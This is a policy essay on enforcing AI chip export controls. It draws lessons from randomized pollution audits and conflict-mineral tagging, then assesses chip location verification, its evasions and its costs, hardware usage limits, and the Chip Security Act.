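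Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for selection. They first estimated each facility's chance of joining from its size, its compliance record and inspections in 1995 and 1996, its emissions, its state's policies and the education of its neighbours. They then estimated the effect of certification on later compliance, correcting for unobserved reasons to join and controlling for the earlier record.

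The estimated effect of certification was a drop of 7.7 percentage points in time out of compliance, or about 28 days a year (Potoski and Prakash round it to 25). The plain averages differ by only four days a year, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. The model implies that the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without the certificate. That is possible, because facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, and those always or never in compliance were the least likely.

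However, nobody can observe that 19%, and the estimate depends on the model's assumptions. One is that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that clean air law mostly dictates equipment and reporting rather than the amount of pollution. But a dirtier plant could still attract more scrutiny or have more equipment that can fail. Potoski and Prakash say the result doesn't depend on this assumption, but without it the model relies on an assumption about the statistical distribution of the unobserved reasons for joining. Their data also count a facility as certified if it joined by late 2001, so some may have spent much of the two years without a certificate.

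Aravind and Christmann (2011) asked whether certified facilities actually followed the standard. Overall, they found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified facilities. Certified facilities that followed the standard well did better than uncertified ones, but those that followed it poorly did not. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), poor implementation meant that a company hadn't put much time or money into maintaining and updating its system. This paper compliance was common enough in Aravind and Christmann's data to hide the gains of the careful companies.

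Splitting certified companies by how fully they implement the standard reveals compliance that exists only on paper, but it doesn't remove selection bias. Companies decide how seriously to take the standard, and a well-run company may both implement it properly and pollute less for other reasons.

The two studies also measured different things. Potoski and Prakash counted violations of air pollution law, including violations of a permit's procedural terms, and didn't test whether emissions fell. A system of assigned duties and regular reviews could well lead a company to file its reports on time without reducing its emissions.

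Other studies also suggest that one certificate can cover very different practices. Yin and Schmeidler's survey of US certificate holders, *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, found wide variation in how facilities carried out the standard. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China took the standard more seriously when their customers monitored them and when they expected penalties for falling short.

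Selection can distort the estimates in either direction. A heavily polluting plant may seek certification to calm its critics and reduce inspections, as Nemati (2019) points out, which would make the certificate look useless or even harmful. A clean plant may have little pollution left to cut. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2016) therefore estimated the effect separately for different levels of toxic releases at US makers of transport equipment, and found a significant reduction in the top 10%. The biggest polluters also improved most in Gujarat, though probably because of the regulator's penalties. None of these ISO 14001 studies assigned the certificate at random, so the Gujarat trial is much stronger evidence about cause and effect.

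### An assessor for a foreign data centre

The Gujarat rules would need some changes to work for chips. In a hypothetical scheme, 40 foreign data centres hold 800,000 advanced chips, and one with 20,000 chips is due for its yearly security assessment. Under the unused BIS guidelines, the company would have needed an accredited assessor, and presumably would have chosen and paid that assessor itself.

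| Step | Old rules in Gujarat | New rules in Gujarat | The data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor | The plant | Researchers, by lottery | The scheme, by lottery among accredited firms |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | A fund that collects a fee for each chip |
| Who re-checks | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | A second team, at 8 of the 40 sites each year |
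| What accuracy earns | Nothing | A bonus in the second year | A higher fee for matching the second team |

The lottery for choosing an assessor would leave out firms that had recently worked for the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI developers, also recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the audited company, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and company. An assessor might keep the same site for two or three years, because a complicated site takes time to learn. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for that reason in fields such as financial auditing.

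If an assessment costs $300,000 and a re-check $150,000, 40 assessments and 8 re-checks a year would cost $13.2 million. That comes to $16.50 per chip, less than 0.1% of the price of a $25,000 chip. A data centre with 20,000 chips would pay $330,000 a year, and the company would never pay its assessor directly.

If companies hired their own assessors instead, the scheme could at least limit how much an assessor depends on one client. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other fields often cap the fees from one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. A company with four sites would pay its assessor $1.2 million a year, so the assessor would need at least $12 million in total annual fees under the 10% limit. That would favour large assessment firms, and the assessor would still have a reason to keep a $1.2 million client happy.

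A second team, from an organisation that never does first assessments, would re-check the site within about ten days. It would look for the same chip serial numbers, test whether former employees' accounts still worked, and compare the guards' rosters. Pollution changes from day to day, so two honest readings in Gujarat normally differed somewhat. Thousands of installed chips don't move in ten days without leaving records, so a large difference in the chip count would be much harder to explain.

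If an assessor falsely passes four sites and each has a 20% chance of a re-check, the second team has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of visiting at least one of them. If fees varied in the same proportions as in Gujarat, the least accurate assessors would earn about $233,000 per site and the most accurate $350,000. Losing accreditation would be a bigger threat than the smaller fee, if the scheme were willing to revoke it.

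The new system could still fail in ways the Gujarat trial didn't test. The host government would have to agree in advance to let the second team in unannounced. The lottery also needs enough qualified firms, and the Pentagon's shortage of assessors suggests there might not be many. BIS is a questionable choice to run the fund, because the US government sometimes wants a sale to go through and sometimes wants a reason to stop one. An assessor who depended on BIS for work might learn which result it preferred. A body run jointly by supplier and recipient governments would be more credible, though slower to set up.

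The regulator's response may matter most. Gujarat's regulator already punished plants, and had cut off the utilities of about 10% of them in the year before the study. Even so, more honest audits mainly changed the behaviour of plants that risked the harshest penalties. If BIS acted only when thousands of chips went missing, a data centre that had lost 50, or had left old accounts open, could receive an accurate and unfavourable report every year and fix nothing.

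## Tagged minerals and chips that report their location

A data centre that passes an audit can ship its chips away the next month, so a supplier could try to track the goods instead. The tin and tantalum industries did this with ore from the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), where mines helped to fund armed groups. Agents put numbered tags on the bags, but smugglers still obtained valid tags for ore from other mines. AI chips should be easier to track, because a chip can hold a secret key and respond to requests over a network. The US Congress is considering a bill that would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. Such a check can show roughly where a chip is, but not who uses it or for what.

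### Tags on bags of ore

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and need these metals for their products must ask each year whether the metals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its nine neighbours. If the metals may have come from there, the company must investigate its supply chain and publish what it finds. The law relies on publicity rather than a ban on minerals that finance armed groups, and it affects mines only through a long chain of questions, from a phone maker to its component suppliers and eventually to the smelter.

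Checks have to happen before ore reaches the smelter, because nobody can tell one mine's metal from another's once they are melted together. The tin and tantalum industries set up a scheme called ITSCI to make these checks. At an approved mine, a government agent weighs each bag of ore, closes it with a numbered tag and records the number, weight and mine in a logbook. After a local processor has cleaned and repacked the ore, an agent adds a second tag. An exporter's shipment should then match the logbooks.

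A tag shows only that someone with a tag closed the bag. Corrupt agents can sell spare tags, and traders can carry ore from a mine that rebels control to the tagging point of an approved mine. Suppose an approved mine can produce 2 tonnes a month but its logbook records 10. The other 8 tonnes came from somewhere else, even though every bag has a genuine tag and the paperwork is consistent. An inspector could detect this by comparing the logbook with the size of the pit and the number of diggers.

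Global Witness, a campaign group, alleged in 2022 that ITSCI had let through large amounts of ore from mines outside the scheme, including some with armed groups or child labour. ITSCI rejected the allegation. A levy on the ore funds the scheme, so the scheme loses income when it turns ore away. In 2024 United Nations investigators reported that M23 rebels had seized the coltan (tantalum ore) mines at Rubaya, and that at least 150 tonnes of coltan had been smuggled into Rwanda and mixed with Rwandan ore.

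Many companies at the end of the supply chain still can't say where their metals came from. GAO estimated that after a first inquiry, 30% of companies could tell whether their minerals came from the region in 2014, and 49% could in 2015. Its review of the 2020 filings found them similar to those of previous years. The early gain shows that companies can learn more when they have to ask, but progress largely stopped while a large share still didn't know.

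### Violence and incomes near the mines

Supporters of section 1502 point to the departure of armed groups from mines it was meant to clean up. The Enough Project, a US group that had campaigned for the law, reported in 2014 that armed groups had left about two thirds of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that surveyors had visited.

Studies of the wider region are much less encouraging. In a 2018 article, Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt compared territories in eastern DRC with different numbers of mines, before and after the law. They reported that battles rose by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28% in territories with an average number of gold mines. In October 2024, GAO concluded that there was no evidence the disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern DRC, and that the rule was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines.

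Both findings can be right. Gold is easy to smuggle because it is worth so much for its weight, but the same value of tin ore needs a lorry. Tags made the bulkier minerals harder to sell, so armed groups had a reason to fight over gold instead. Parker and Vadheim offered another explanation in 2017. An armed group that regularly taxes a mine has some interest in protecting the people who work there, but it may loot them instead when the mine's income collapses.

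The law affected incomes mostly because many buyers avoided the region altogether, which was cheaper than tracing ore. Parker, Foltz and Elsea estimated in 2016 that the law raised the probability of infant deaths in villages near the affected mines by at least 143%, probably because mothers could afford less health care.

These estimates can't fully separate the law's effects from those of other events. The Congolese president suspended small-scale mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, just after the law passed, and the M23 rebellion began in 2012. But GAO and the academic studies agree that violence didn't fall. The boycott hurt careful mines as well as careless ones, as Nvidia's suspension of shipments to Southeast Asia affected both careful and careless data centres.

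### How a chip's reply limits its distance

A chip has one big advantage over a bag of ore, which is that its identity is inside it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes how to use that identity to check a chip's location:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number, known as a challenge.
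2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only this chip holds, and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature. A correct one shows which chip replied, and the chip can't have prepared the reply earlier because the number is new.
4. The server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge left, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way:

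5 × 300 = 1,500 km

In optical fibre, light travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the limit falls to 1,000 km. The chip also takes time to compute its signature, so the true distance is even shorter.

A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, while a slow one could mean distance or just a poor connection. This suits export controls, because officials mainly want to know that a chip isn't in China. A chip in Johor, Malaysia, that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from the server. Ruling out China is much harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so the chip would have to answer a local server within one millisecond.

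IAPS illustrates the method with measured network delays. A chip in Tokyo would take about 4.7 milliseconds to reach a server in Osaka. Light in fibre travels 933 km in that time, so the chip can't be in China. If a smuggler had moved the chip to Shanghai, it would take about 24 milliseconds, and it could be anywhere within 4,848 km of the server. Officials would know only that the chip could be in China, and would have to investigate.

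The result depends on the signal speed officials assume. If they allow for a smuggler who uses radio or satellite links, which can be faster than fibre, they have to use the speed of light in a vacuum. The Tokyo chip could then be up to 1,400 km from Osaka, just far enough to include Shanghai. IAPS warns that under this stricter assumption, chips that haven't been moved might fail the test more than half the time. Suppose 5 of 100 data centres have moved their chips to China and half of the other 95 fail the test. Officials would get about 53 alerts, 48 of them false. Placing more servers near the data centres would reduce false alerts.

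Satellite positioning is far more precise, to within a few metres, but it works badly inside a data centre and is easy to fake. Researchers have built equipment for about $200 that can fake the signals.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has built a version of this test. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the software measures the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers and can indicate which country a chip is in. Customers choose whether to install it. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes it as part of a service that also reports power use, workload and faults, and as about as accurate as ordinary internet geolocation, which estimates a computer's location from its network address. The software is useful to an honest operator who wants to show customers or officials where its chips are, but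 a smuggler won't install it.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Support grew in November after the Megaspeed affair, and the Speaker of the House described a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators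 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The bill had not become law by that date.

The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year after the law passed to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The requirement is more flexible than the bill's reputation suggests, because either a network test or periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the auditors came. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the point is clear from the text. If the department chose only periodic audits, the new law would rely on the kind of visit that failed to settle where Megaspeed's chips were.

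Industry's public and private positions seem to differ. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster supports the bill, so his account is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's own software makes it more believable.

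Evidence from trials is limited. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have made a rudimentary version of the test work on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Nvidia's own version will reportedly come first to its Blackwell chips. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a data centre's owner tried to cheat the test.

Estimates of the cost have risen. IAPS thought in 2024 that a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald allow up to $1 million for the chip software alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. If the system covers a million chips, even the higher server figure is only $12.50 per chip per year. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET expects the system to give investigators leads rather than proof, and recommends that a third party certified by BIS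 run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands, which no licence or sales record now guarantees.

### Decoys, detours and boxes

The weakest part of the method may be the secret key. If a smuggler can copy it out of a chip, a cheap computer in Johor can answer the challenges while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The ITSCI tag failed in the same way, because it could be separated from the minerals it described. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia didn't design its key storage to resist an advanced attacker with the chip in a laboratory. Such an attacker might extract the keys with ion beams or laser microscopes.

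They propose to identify the chip by its physical quirks instead. No two chips are alike, even from the same production line. Tee and Happel wrote a program in which the many processors on one chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms a fingerprint. The server would start each test with a different random number, so the chip would produce a new fingerprint that its owner couldn't have saved earlier. The maker would record many fingerprints for every chip before selling it.

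On 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and every time when Tee and Happel ran it twice and kept the better match. That is a good result for a first test, but an exporter would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips. Tee and Happel also don't yet know whether fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up or travel.

Each run also took about 2.9 seconds, which is too slow for a location test that depends on a few milliseconds. A 1% variation in running time, or a 1% speedup by the owner, would hide a delay of 29 milliseconds. A signal in fibre can travel 2,900 km and back in that time, enough to cover a move from Malaysia to southern China. The fingerprint would still identify the chip that replied, but locating it would require a separate, faster test.

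An owner could also tamper with the delays, since adding delay makes a chip's position less certain. In an experiment that IAPS cites, attackers shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of going unnoticed. But this works against systems that estimate an exact position. If officials only check whether a chip is close enough to rule out China, a delayed reply makes the chip look more suspicious.

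Speeding up a chip's reply is more useful to a smuggler than delaying it. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours that a private fibre line avoids, so a system that assumes typical internet speeds will place a chip on such a line too close to the server. IAPS estimates that leasing a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a large smuggling operation could afford. A private line still can't beat the speed of light, so a system that uses that limit is safe from this trick, though it produces more false alerts. Attackers could also take over the servers. Researchers have shown that controlling a third of them can move a chip's apparent position by about 700 km, which is a reason to keep the servers out of the Chinese government's reach.

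No version of the network test works on a chip that is switched off, so, as Avellar and Grunewald note, it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. It couldn't have located any of Megaspeed's missing chips that were still in boxes. Officials could set a date by which each chip must report, and treat a long failure to report as a reason to investigate. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would work for chips in boxes and disturb owners little, since data centres already replace about nine in every 2,000 chips a year because of faults.

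*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that tracking doesn't match the way companies build, deploy and move chips. The objection has some merit between the factory and the data centre, where many distributors and resellers handle the chips. It is weaker once the chips are running, which is when they are useful to a barred customer.

The test doesn't have to be perfect to raise a smuggler's costs. US prosecutors allege that the smugglers in the Supermicro case put up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to satisfy inspectors, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant. Dummy servers would fail the test because they can't sign a challenge. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who bought 2,400 chips through a shell company, installed them in a Malaysian data centre to fool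 inspectors and then shipped them to China. A single check in Malaysia would have found every chip in place, but monthly checks would have revealed that they had left. BIS has too few inspectors to go back every month, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the agency's resources "extremely constrained".

### Hardware that limits or reports use

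A chip can be in its approved location and still serve the wrong customer, as with the Chinese engineers who trained models in Malaysia. Its location also doesn't show whether guards protect the site, whether an intruder could steal model weights, or whether a developer tested its model for dangers.

Some researchers therefore want chips that can limit or report what they do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two ways to limit use. One is to cap how fast chips communicate beyond a set number, so that owners could run many small jobs but not combine thousands of chips to train one large model. The other is an "offline licence", which a chip uses up as it computes. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner gets another.

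An offline licence would give chip suppliers the lasting leverage that nuclear suppliers get from reactor fuel. A recipient that broke its promises could keep the chips but would soon need a new licence, and a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. Recipients would see this as a risk, since a foreign government could shut down their data centres by withholding licences.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a more ambitious idea: a secure processor would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and enforce rules that governments could update. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses these along with whole servers that would refuse to run work that broke the rules. It also proposes sensors outside the chips to log power use, and separate trusted chips on which inspectors could test whether a declared model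 had the required properties. Testing on trusted chips comes closest to checking AI safety practice because it examines the model itself, but it would still need an agreed test and a developer would have to declare the model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a strong FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, since officials could trust the rules to hold wherever the chip was. Such a mechanism seems some way off. CNAS says that chipmakers would have to strengthen existing security features considerably to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chips. H100s have a feature to stop owners from reinstalling older, weaker software, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that it is probably not secure enough. Chips that companies have already sold may never support such controls.

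### Back doors and Chinese buyers

Nvidia has campaigned against any requirement that might weaken its chips, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a system. CNAS cites a precedent for this concern, the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in way for officials to read private data. New software that listens for outside messages could also contain a mistake that attackers exploit.

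A location test needs much less access than the Clipper chip gave. The chip receives a number and returns a signature, and the test doesn't need to see the owner's data or models. It places the chip within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide, which reveals little that the shipping records don't. Nvidia's own service collects more, including how hard the chips are working, which could tell a competitor something about an operator's business. CAIS Action Fund campaigns for the bill, and its *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. The clause answers the fear that this law would require a kill switch, but it also means the bill wouldn't require offline licences. A later Congress could change the clause, and foreign buyers will know that.

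In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed back-door risks in the H20 chip, and mentioned American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing also wants companies to buy Huawei chips, so its complaint may owe as much to industrial policy as to security. Buyers elsewhere could also decide that tracked chips are a security risk, especially if Chinese suppliers offer chips that don't report their location.

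IAPS replies that location checks could reduce the need for export bans and licence requirements that cover whole countries. A data centre operator in Malaysia might welcome monthly location checks if they replaced the licence it has needed since November 2026. But neither the November rule nor the Chip Security Act, as far as its supporters and critics describe it, offers that exchange, so Malaysian buyers would have to both accept the tracking and apply for the licence.
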